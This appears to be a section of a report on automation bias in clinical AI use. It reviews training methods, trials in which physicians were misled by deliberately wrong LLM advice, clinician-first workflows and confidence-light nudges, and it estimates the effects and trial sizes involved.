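The most useful error rate tells clinicians how often outputs like the one on the screen are wrong. In another sepsis study that Nguyen and colleagues describe, about 3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. At that rate, a tool that catches 85% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of other patients would flag about 26 patients correctly and 145 wrongly in every 1,000, so only 15% of its alerts would be right. Clinicians may not ask for this figure if they assume that someone has already checked the tool. *Doctors vs.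 Algorithms* (2026) suggests that its participants, who received no information about validation, may have believed the AI was validated and free of errors.

Finally, she can ask whether the explanation describes what the model used. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heatmap methods produce explanations that don't depend on the underlying model. A developer can test this by altering the highlighted area and checking whether the prediction changes. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models* that a language model's reasoning steps may be a plausible after-the-fact justification.

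The model's explanation can still be worth checking against the patient's record. Mahajan and colleagues note that contradictions and omissions in the reasoning can accompany wrong answers, so a clinician who finds one should look more closely. A coherent explanation is weaker evidence, because the model can also write one for a wrong diagnosis.

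## Training clinicians to recognise these biases

A clinician may know which questions to ask about an AI output but forget to ask them on a busy shift, or ask them and get the answers wrong. Training is supposed to prevent both errors, but courses differ in what they try to change.

| Training | What clinicians do | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Naming biases | Learn definitions and examples of biases | Whether they notice that a bias may be at work |
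| Deliberate reflection | Write down the findings for and against each diagnosis | How they reason through a difficult case |
| Look-alike diseases | Compare diseases that cause similar symptoms | What they know about telling those diseases apart |
| Seeded-error practice | Judge cases with AI output that is sometimes wrong, then get feedback | When they accept or reject AI advice |

Researchers have tested reflection, lessons on bias and exercises with look-alike cases mainly on doctors and students working without AI. These older trials are still relevant because many AI courses use the same methods.

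### Teaching the names of biases

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested whether students who learn about two biases make fewer of the resulting errors. Of 191 senior medical students on a four-week emergency medicine placement at McMaster University in Canada, 145 attended a 90-minute seminar and 46 had the same time for private study. The seminar covered availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because similar cases come easily to mind, and a form of premature closure. It taught students to monitor their own thinking, recognise when a bias might be at work and take a deliberate step against it. They then practised on cases and got feedback.

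More than three weeks later, the students took an exam that included six test cases. Two cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated finger joint next to a broken bone in the hand. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one, such as a lung abscess that looked like pneumonia. The other two had only one diagnosis and tested whether the seminar made students search too much.

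| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Recognised the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups named a second diagnosis in cases that had none more often than they searched for one in cases that had one. The students were evidently willing to keep looking, but they couldn't tell which cases required it.

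The study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Sherbino and colleagues also didn't randomise the students, and the trained and untrained groups came from different school years. Any effect may have faded within three weeks, although an earlier pilot by the same team found none immediately after training. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors might benefit more, because beginners rely less on quick, intuitive judgement.

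Other researchers have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins on diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases. According to *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, Chew and colleagues found that final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases built around common biases. These results are some evidence that such teaching can work. But all three teams used cases designed to provoke particular biases, so even the successful studies don't establish that the teaching reduces doctors' errors with patients.

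The evidence from surgery is limited. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies and found only two in which training or reflection reduced errors. In one of them, neurosurgeons who completed an eight-week mindfulness course made fewer errors on an attention test than a control group, but we can't infer much from this about their decisions in surgery.

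Bias teaching also depends on clinicians suspecting that their own reasoning could be biased. In a survey that Aylmore and colleagues describe, 83% of 242 orthopaedic surgeons considered themselves above-average diagnosticians and none thought they were below average. Experts can't reliably identify biases in other people's reasoning either. In 2016, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked specialists in diagnostic error to name the biases in written accounts of how doctors had worked up a case. The specialists hardly agreed, and they found twice as many biases when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, even though the reasoning was identical.

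### Missing knowledge as the main cause of error

Norman and colleagues argued in 2017 that missing knowledge explains more diagnostic errors than biases do. In several experiments, doctors told to be careful and systematic were no more accurate than doctors told to be fast, although slowing down should reduce errors if biases in quick thinking are the main cause. In another experiment, a checklist of questions about biased thinking did not help, while a list of 25 possible diagnoses did. Senior doctors also usually make fewer errors than junior ones, as we would expect if knowledge matters.

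Norman and colleagues accept that biases and knowledge gaps both contribute to diagnostic errors and that existing studies can't separate the two well. Their view also conflicts with the research reviewed by Rosbach and colleagues, which attributes most of them to faulty judgement. But researchers often make such attributions after they know that the diagnosis was wrong, and the experiment with the specialists shows how much this knowledge can inflate the number of biases they find.

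Knowledge seems to protect clinicians only partly against wrong AI suggestions. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestions were wrong. These readers presumably knew how to read a mammogram, but they also needed to know when to doubt the software.

### Reflection and look-alike diseases

In deliberate reflection, a doctor returns to a case after making a first diagnosis. She lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it and those she would expect but can't find. She then does the same for the alternatives and decides whether to change her diagnosis. This requires her to use what she knows about each disease, unlike a general instruction to think harder.

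The evidence for reflection is mostly favourable. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* gives odds ratios of 2.03 for second-year residents and 2.31 for first-year residents, which would mean that reflection doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. However, each confidence interval is symmetric around its figure, which is unusual for odds ratios, so the figures may be mislabelled average test scores. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which reflection did not always correct misdiagnoses caused by availability bias in cases of dengue fever.

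In most of these experiments, the researchers told doctors to reflect on each case, but a doctor at work has to decide when to reflect. In 2015, Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their diagnoses to review. About half of the cases contained errors, but residents changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those. A course in reflection therefore has to teach doctors when to use it, unless the hospital builds reflection into the workflow.

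*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested training meant to protect doctors from this bias after the session ended. The researchers randomly assigned 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to practise on diseases that cause jaundice or on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. In a two-hour exercise, residents diagnosed written cases, compared the findings for each possible disease and listed those that best distinguished the diseases. They then checked their lists against tables prepared by four experts.

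A week later, in what seemed to be a separate study, each resident read several cases with a diagnosis attached and rated how likely it was to be right. One of these cases was either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three inflammatory bowel disease, but all six had other diagnoses. A resident who had just read about hepatitis might therefore wrongly diagnose it in the cases that resembled it.

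The table arranges the average accuracy scores, which run from 0 to 1, by which diseases the residents had practised.

| | After a misleading case | Without a misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had practised on the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Practice raised scores by 0.16 when a misleading case had come first (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). When no misleading case had come first, the difference was only 0.05 and could be due to chance. Residents who had practised on the relevant diseases also named the misleading diagnosis in about one case in ten, compared with one in five for the others. But the cases were difficult, and even the residents who had practised scored well below half.

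The protection lasted at least a week, and Mamede and colleagues doubt that a single session would protect residents for much longer. They compare the training to a vaccine that needs several doses. The protection also seems to have been limited to the diseases practised, because a misleading case still lowered the scores of residents who had practised on the other group of diseases. A hospital would therefore need a separate exercise for each set of diseases that doctors often confuse.

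A wrong AI diagnosis could mislead a doctor much as a recent case can, by bringing a plausible disease to mind. A doctor who knows which findings distinguish that disease from the alternatives is more likely to notice that the patient doesn't fit the diagnosis. The trial involved no AI, so this is still a hypothesis, and an AI's arguments may be harder to resist than the memory of one patient.

### An exercise with seeded errors

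Practice with seeded errors trains clinicians to decide whether to accept a particular piece of AI advice. A hospital might give emergency doctors 12 archived or invented cases, with correct AI output in eight and a seeded error in four. The doctors know that there are errors but not how many. In one invented case, a 58-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back.

1. The doctor reads the case without AI. She writes down aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and says she is 60% sure. Her main reason is that the man's blood pressure differs between his arms.
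2. The AI output appears. It argues fluently for a heart attack, citing changes on the heart tracing, and recommends blood-thinning drugs. It leaves out the blood pressure difference.
3. She checks the output against the record and gives a final diagnosis, her confidence and the reason for keeping or changing her answer. Suppose she changes it to a heart attack.
4. She learns immediately that the man had a dissection, that blood thinners could have killed him and that she has made a harmful switch.
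5. In the debriefing, the instructor asks what persuaded her and which finding could have exposed the error. She then gets a similar case in which the AI correctly diagnoses a heart attack, so that she also practises accepting good advice.

The session also needs cases that doctors often get wrong on their own and the AI gets right. Otherwise, a doctor could do well by ignoring the AI.

If one in three AI outputs in a training session is wrong, doctors get plenty of practice in an hour, but they may come to expect the same error rate at work, so the instructor should tell them how often the hospital's AI is wrong. Errors this AI has made are better training material than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. In the debriefing, telling a doctor "you overlooked the blood pressure" is more useful than "you anchored", since even specialists can't agree on which bias caused an error.

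Some medical schools already do something similar. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes plans at the University of Missouri for students to identify which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are made up. This trains students to check text, but it can't show whether the AI changed their minds, because they don't have to commit to a diagnosis first.

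In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that it had changed their ranking, but apparently not whether the new ranking was more accurate.

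Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led debriefing, which could correct this. Their pilot doesn't test whether practice works, because every student took part and there was no later test. The weakest students gained most, but chance variation between the two rankings could explain part of that.

### Physicians misled after 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations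 for three of the cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss on those three cases would be about 40 points.

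The physicians were therefore still vulnerable to wrong advice after their training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. Qazi and colleagues aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, according to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and did not set out to test the training.

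The 14 points also include the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received on the same three cases. Suppose physicians would score 70% on those cases without AI, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. The two groups would then differ by 28 points, of which 15 would be help that one group didn't get and 13 would be harm from the wrong advice. The trial needed a group with no AI to separate these two effects.

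*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions with no AI, with accurate AI explanations or with plausible but wrong ones. The wrong explanations made students less accurate than those without AI, while accurate explanations didn't improve their answers. Students were more confident with AI, and those who saw wrong explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or not.

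### Whether the AI matters or only the error

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A colleague's note or a referral letter that wrongly says a patient has pneumonia might mislead a physician just as easily as an AI's advice. If so, the lower scores in the trial by Qazi and colleagues are evidence that wrong advice is dangerous, but not that physicians trusted it because it came from a machine.

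In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Aylmore and colleagues describe an experiment without AI in which orthopaedic surgeons solved cases that came with an incorrect referral diagnosis. The researchers found confirmation bias in 26.3% of the surgeons' initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones.

To determine whether physicians were responding to the AI label or to wrong advice in general, the researchers would need a control group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, supposedly from an experienced colleague. They would also need a group that received the error-free version from the same supposed colleague, because physicians may use correct advice from the two sources to different degrees. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points with either label, the physicians would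 be responding to wrong advice in general. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points with the AI label and 6 with the colleague label, the 8-point difference would be due to the belief that the advice came from an AI.

The objection doesn't make the errors less harmful to patients, and it leaves open whether the physicians checked the advice carefully enough. But whether AI misleads people more than other sources do should influence what courses teach. In either case, doctors need practice in checking any diagnosis they are given. If AI misleads them more, they also need to learn how its errors differ from a colleague's.

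### What the trial of 60 trained physicians compared

The results of a related trial appear more encouraging about training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan took AI training that included language models, then diagnosed up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time per case.

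The researchers randomised access to the language model after all the physicians had finished the training. The 27.5 points therefore measure the benefit of having the model among physicians trained to use it. The paper concludes that the result shows a critical need for AI education, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training contributed to the benefit.

An earlier trial is not a reliable substitute for the missing comparison. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave a language model to half of 50 physicians and found no significant improvement. The physicians in Pakistan gained much more, and their training may be the reason. But the trials also differed in the physicians and where they worked, and possibly in the cases and the model, any of which could explain the larger gain.

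In both trials, the language model alone outperformed the physicians who used it. In the Pakistani trial, it scored 11.5 points higher than they did, so they must have missed or rejected some of its good advice despite their training. Qazi and colleagues' trial measured a different problem, the harm from wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also involved only AI-trained physicians, 72 in total, and tested a nudge rather than the training.

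### DEFT-AI on the ward

Trainees also consult AI while treating patients, and a supervisor can use those moments for teaching. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) proposed a method for this, DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation). They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

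Suppose a resident reports that an 80-year-old woman has become confused and that a chatbot suggests a urinary infection. The supervisor first asks what diagnosis the resident herself would make and why, and what she typed into the chatbot. The supervisor then turns to the evidence. The urine contains bacteria, but the woman has no fever, and her blood sodium is low. Finally, the supervisor asks whether the resident read the sources the chatbot cited and how she checked its answer.

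For feedback, the resident considers where her reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which was right. She may have suspected a new blood pressure drug, for example, but dropped the idea. The supervisor then fills the gaps in her knowledge by explaining that many older people have bacteria in their urine without an infection and that some drugs lower sodium. Finally, he recommends how to use AI next time, for example by including the medication list in the prompt and leaving out her suspected diagnosis.

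This conversation combines reflection, knowledge of look-alike conditions and practice with a real AI output. In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill points out that supervisors can start using it the next day without new software. Hill also warns that residents will use AI badly and in private if their teachers never discuss it.

The method has a weakness if the resident reads the AI's answer before telling the supervisor about the case, because the resident may then sincerely describe the AI's reasoning as her own. A student guideline from the University of British Columbia, UBC (2026), avoids this by changing the first step to "What is MY differential before AI?" If the student writes down the answer, the supervisor can also see whether the AI changed the student's mind. But supervisors on a ward often don't know the right diagnosis yet, so they may need to return to the case when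 the test results arrive.

The evidence for DEFT-AI is mostly expert opinion. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed it in a review article and did not report a trial of it. Educators adopted it quickly. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology recommends it in a handout, AAAAI (2026), as a way to counter automation bias and skill erosion, and the University of California, San Francisco offers a teaching resource, *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. This adoption shows that teachers find the method sensible and easy to use, but not that their trainees make fewer errors.

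A study by Xin and colleagues, described by Ong and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence on supervised AI use. It followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital placements, where they used AI tools while supervised by senior clinicians. Students who engaged more with AI later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and the pilot by Hayden and colleagues is a good reason to distrust such ratings. Keener students may also use AI more and report more progress.

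### A trial of the training itself

To find out whether training works, researchers would have to assign doctors to it at random. Half could take a course in which they practise with AI output containing deliberate errors and receive feedback. The other half would spend the same number of hours on the same cases, with ordinary teaching and no AI. Both groups would learn the same medicine, so any difference between them should come from the practice with AI output.

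All doctors would take a test before the course, a week after it and again six months later, with new cases each time. For each case, they would record a first judgement, see the AI output and then give a final answer. The AI would be right in half of the cases. The main outcomes would be harmful switches and missed corrections, each as a share of the cases where that error was possible. If the course reduced harmful switches by increasing missed corrections, it would only have made doctors more suspicious of the AI.

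Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If each test has 24 cases and doctors are right in 60% of them on their own, each doctor would have about seven chances to make a harmful switch and five to miss a correction. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians made each of these errors in about 35% of the cases where they could. To have an 80% probability of detecting a fall from 35% to 25%, researchers would need roughly 330 such chances in each group if all decisions were independent. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, which raises the number. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, and a fifth of the doctors dropping out before the last test, the trial would need about 120 doctors in each group, compared with 22 in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

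The test should also measure whether the training transfers. Some cases should involve diseases the course did not cover, and some of the advice should come from a different AI tool with a different format. If doctors improved only on familiar diseases, the course would resemble the exercise by Mamede and colleagues, and hospitals would have to repeat it for many conditions. In a few cases, doctors should get a second look without any AI output, because they sometimes change their minds for reasons other than the AI's advice.

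A course can change which cases count towards the rate of missed corrections. If it improves doctors' first judgements, the cases they still get wrong will tend to be the hardest, where they may also be least able to recognise good advice. That rate could then rise even though they had become better doctors. The researchers should therefore also report how many final answers were right among all cases with correct advice and among all cases with wrong advice.

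The result after six months would matter most to a hospital. If harmful switches fell from 35% to 20% just after the course but were back at 33% by the last test, doctors would need regular refreshers. Airline pilots already have to pass simulator tests every six months to ensure that they haven't lost skills through using the autopilot, according to AAMC.

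## Procedures at the moment of decision

A doctor who took a course on automation bias six months ago may not think of the bias when an AI's answer appears on her screen. A fixed procedure can help because it doesn't depend on her suspecting a bias. One such procedure, called cognitive forcing, requires clinicians to reason deliberately before accepting an answer. Hospitals can build such procedures into their software, and clinicians can practise them until they are routine.

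Suppose a 50-year-old woman who often has migraines comes in with a severe headache. The doctor thinks it is another migraine, and a language model that has the notes produces the same diagnosis. Four short steps could keep the doctor from missing a bleed around the brain.

| Step | In this case | Bias it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement and confidence before seeing the AI's answer | Migraine, 70% sure | Anchoring, automation bias |
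| Name one finding that would prove the AI wrong | Blood on a CT scan | Confirmation bias |
| List an alternative diagnosis | Bleeding around the brain | Premature closure |
| Pause if the AI's answer conflicts with bedside findings | The pain peaked within a minute and her neck is stiff | Automation bias, algorithm aversion |

By recording her judgement first, the doctor forms a view before the AI's diagnosis can pull it in any direction. Her confidence also tells her what to do about a disagreement. If a question has only two possible answers and her errors are independent of the AI's, then

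odds that she is right when they disagree = (her chance of being right / her chance of being wrong) × (AI's chance of being wrong / AI's chance of being right)

If the AI is right 85% of the time and a clinician who disagrees with it is 95% sure of her own answer, she will be right in 77% of such disagreements. If she is 60% sure, she will be right in only 21%. These figures hold only if her confidence matches how often she is right.

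Naming a finding that would count against the AI's suggestion makes a clinician look for evidence she might otherwise ignore. She has to be able to check for the finding, and it should be rare when the AI is right. Nausea, for example, would not help distinguish migraine from intracranial bleeding, because it is common in both.

An alternative diagnosis keeps the clinician searching, because she needs a reason to prefer the first diagnosis. She should think of the alternative herself. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often when GPT-4 gave them a list of five possibilities.

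The pause guards against ignoring bedside findings because they conflict with the AI's output, and against dismissing that output without checking why they conflict. The doctor examines the patient again and checks what information the AI received. If the conflict remains, she asks a colleague. Here the stiff neck conflicts with both her diagnosis and the AI's, so the pause could expose an error they share.

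Researchers have tested the first step with clinicians who use AI, but the evidence for considering alternatives comes mainly from studies without AI. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) cites two experiments in which anchoring was weaker when people considered evidence against their first belief.

Delays can also force people to think. *The Challenge of Bias Mitigation in Clinical AI Decision Support*, by van Berkel, de Jong and colleagues, describes a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which lay participants either had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's recommendation or had to ask for it. They relied on the AI less, which is an improvement only when its advice is wrong. A busy doctor might spend the 30 seconds on something else, and an overconfident doctor might never ask for the advice she needs.

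### What happens when clinicians commit first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared AI-first and clinician-first work among 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI showed its confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or higher with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after entering their own answers.

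The 60% cutoff for showing a triangle makes it possible to separate anchoring from sensible use of the AI, because the AI's confidence is almost the same just below the cutoff as just above it. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings with an AI confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those at 60% to 65%. Clinician-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. They gave nearly all of their answers before seeing any triangles, so most of their 15-point jump must come from differences between the findings. The jump was 13 points larger in the AI-first group, and this difference is a better estimate of the triangles' effect than that group's full 28-point jump.

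The effect came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, AI-first radiologists reported it 76% of the time and clinician-first radiologists 65%. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into urgent findings, but they compared urgent and non-urgent findings only after seeing the main results.

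Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the clinician-first group. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored higher, at 93%. It is more useful to look separately at accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, using the findings on which experts usually agree.

| | AI-first | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
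| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

When clinicians made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, their accuracy was 2 points lower where the AI was right and 4 points higher where it was wrong, though both differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, this procedure would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. Accuracy also weights missed findings and false alarms equally, although a missed finding may do more harm.

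Radiologists who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 answers afterward. They switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of disagreements. Because a finding is either present or absent, either the radiologist or the AI is right in any disagreement. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements that remained at the end. Answering first protected the radiologists from the AI's errors but also kept them from benefiting when it was correct.

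Fogliato and colleagues write that people find it hard to reverse a decision because they have already put effort into it, find contradiction uncomfortable, and tend to look for evidence that they were right. One study linked reversals to more regret, even when the outcome improved. A recorded answer can therefore become an anchor itself. The AI-first radiologists were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so the clinician-first group may have missed another chance to correct its errors.

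Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were much more willing to change their minds. In the clinician-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps changed in 44% of cases after physicians consulted the language model. A third of that group typed only the required input into the model, yet all of them changed some answers.

One possible reason is that the software showed the physician's diagnoses beside the model's and criticised both, and the trial required physicians to keep or revise their answers. The Mars radiologists could simply move on to the next image. Adding a diagnosis to a list is also easier than changing a "no" to a "yes", because it doesn't mean admitting an error.

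In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-first and clinician-first groups both did better than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the clinician-first group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong AI categories about equally often in both orders. Given these results, hospitals have little reason to expect better decisions from clinician-first work alone.

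The better reason to work this way is still that it leaves a record of the clinician's independent judgement. Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, adds that trainees who always start from an AI's list never practise making their own.

A doctor can make her first answer easier to revise by labeling it provisional and writing down what would change it before she sees the AI's output. For a patient with a headache, she might write "migraine, unless the pain came on suddenly". If the AI disagrees, the software could then prompt her to keep or revise her answer and give one reason. Everett and colleagues' results are consistent with this approach, but their study didn't test it separately.

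### A nudge for trained physicians

A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to steer people without forcing them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, tested one. The same team had earlier found that wrong advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. In the new trial, 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance and put clinically significant errors into three of them.

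The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a two-part nudge, which the trial's registry entry describes. A line at the top stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets. Each recommendation also had a coloured light based on the average confidence in it of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

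Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so the trial can't show whether the figure helped or the lights accounted for the whole difference.

The abstract gives one result for all six cases, without separating wrong advice from correct advice. This matters because half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, a much higher share than a hospital should accept. The table shows three combinations of effects that would each produce a 7.6-point gain in the trial, and what each would mean if the AI were wrong in 10% of cases.

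| Effect when the advice is wrong | Effect when the advice is correct | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the last row, the nudge makes physicians suspicious of good advice as well as bad, and a hospital that adopted it would get worse decisions. The overall result can't rule this out.

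### If the confidence signal is wrong

The trial probably tested the lights under favourable conditions. The researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that differed from what it would normally write and had a good chance of detecting the errors. In routine use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. A model from the same family may assign high confidence to the same mistakes, and the other two models may share some of them if they were trained on similar texts. The light could then be orange or green on the errors that physicians most need to catch.

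Averaging can also hide a warning. Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 90%. If two models are 100% confident in a recommendation and the third is 75% confident, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. The light would also be orange if all three were 95% confident, so it doesn't show the third model's lower confidence, which might be the only sign of an error.

Whether the lights help depends on how many of the AI's wrong recommendations they mark red. In an invented example, an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and physicians accept half of the wrong ones when there are no lights. With lights, they accept 20% of the wrong recommendations marked red and 60% of the other wrong ones, because a light that isn't red reassures them.

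| | Wrong recommendations marked red | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No lights | | 50 |
| Good signal | 80 of 100 | 28 |
| Poor signal | 20 of 100 | 52 |

The poor signal does slightly more harm than having no lights. Under these assumptions, the lights must mark more than a quarter of the errors red to prevent any harm. They would also mark some correct recommendations red, and physicians might reject those.

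Misplaced reassurance could have a larger effect than this. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when a citation seemed to support it. Researchers could test the lights directly by showing some physicians green lights on wrong advice and red lights on correct advice. Before using such lights, a hospital should check their calibration on its own cases, including cases the AI actually gets wrong.

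### Ophthalmologists on three ways to reduce anchoring

Bach and colleagues studied eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark who already worked with an AI's coloured labels. The AI checks each image for two signs of diabetic eye disease, tiny bulges in blood vessels and small bleeds, and labels it green, yellow or red. When all of a patient's images were green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of about 15. But a green label means only that the AI detected neither sign, and one doctor remembered a green image that contained a large tumour.

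The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype with three changes intended to reduce anchoring.

- **Hear the story first:** the doctor views the images and enters a diagnosis before seeing any AI labels.
- **Decision justification:** a doctor who has found an abnormality writes down the reasons before seeing the AI's assessment.
- **Consider the opposite:** if the doctor finds nothing but the AI does, the software shows what the AI found.

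Three of the six doctors could not imagine that the changes would improve their diagnoses, which they believed were already as accurate as they could be. The other three expected more accurate but slower diagnoses. One of them said that "efficiency is king today" and that doctors often knowingly compromise. The doctors who relied on the labels for a quick overview disliked losing them, while those who already looked at the images first didn't mind.

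Four doctors thought "consider the opposite" would be the most useful for catching things they had missed. It interrupts only over a specific disagreement, which may explain its appeal. Some disliked the feeling that the software was checking their work, especially those who had often seen it mistake harmless pigment for disease. The prototype also offers little protection from errors that the doctor and the AI share. If neither finds anything, it displays a message that the AI found no signs of disease, which could make a doctor who has missed something more confident.

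Several doctors objected to writing justifications because they already described abnormalities in the patient's record, but one thought it important to document why she disagreed with the AI. Doing so could help colleagues understand the decision, but it may also worry doctors about legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

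The interviews measured opinions rather than errors, so the doctors who saw no room for improvement may have been either right or overconfident. All six thought the changes could help inexperienced colleagues learn. Bach and colleagues suggest switching on such safeguards periodically rather than for every patient.

### The cost in minutes

Van Berkel and colleagues warn that most methods for reducing bias work by slowing clinicians down, which cancels the time AI was supposed to save. They expect busy clinicians to become frustrated and abandon these methods. For a doctor who sees 60 cases a day, a 30-second check on each case would add 30 minutes of work.

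| Cases checked | Number per day | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60 | 30 minutes |
| Conflicts only, if 30% of cases conflict | 18 | 9 minutes |
| Conflicts only, if 20% conflict | 12 | 6 minutes |
| Conflicts only, if 5% conflict | 3 | 1.5 minutes |

A conflict rate of 30% is realistic for difficult questions. In the dermatology experiment, only the physician or only the model was right in about 30% of decisions. Radiologists who read routine scans with accurate software would have far fewer conflicts.

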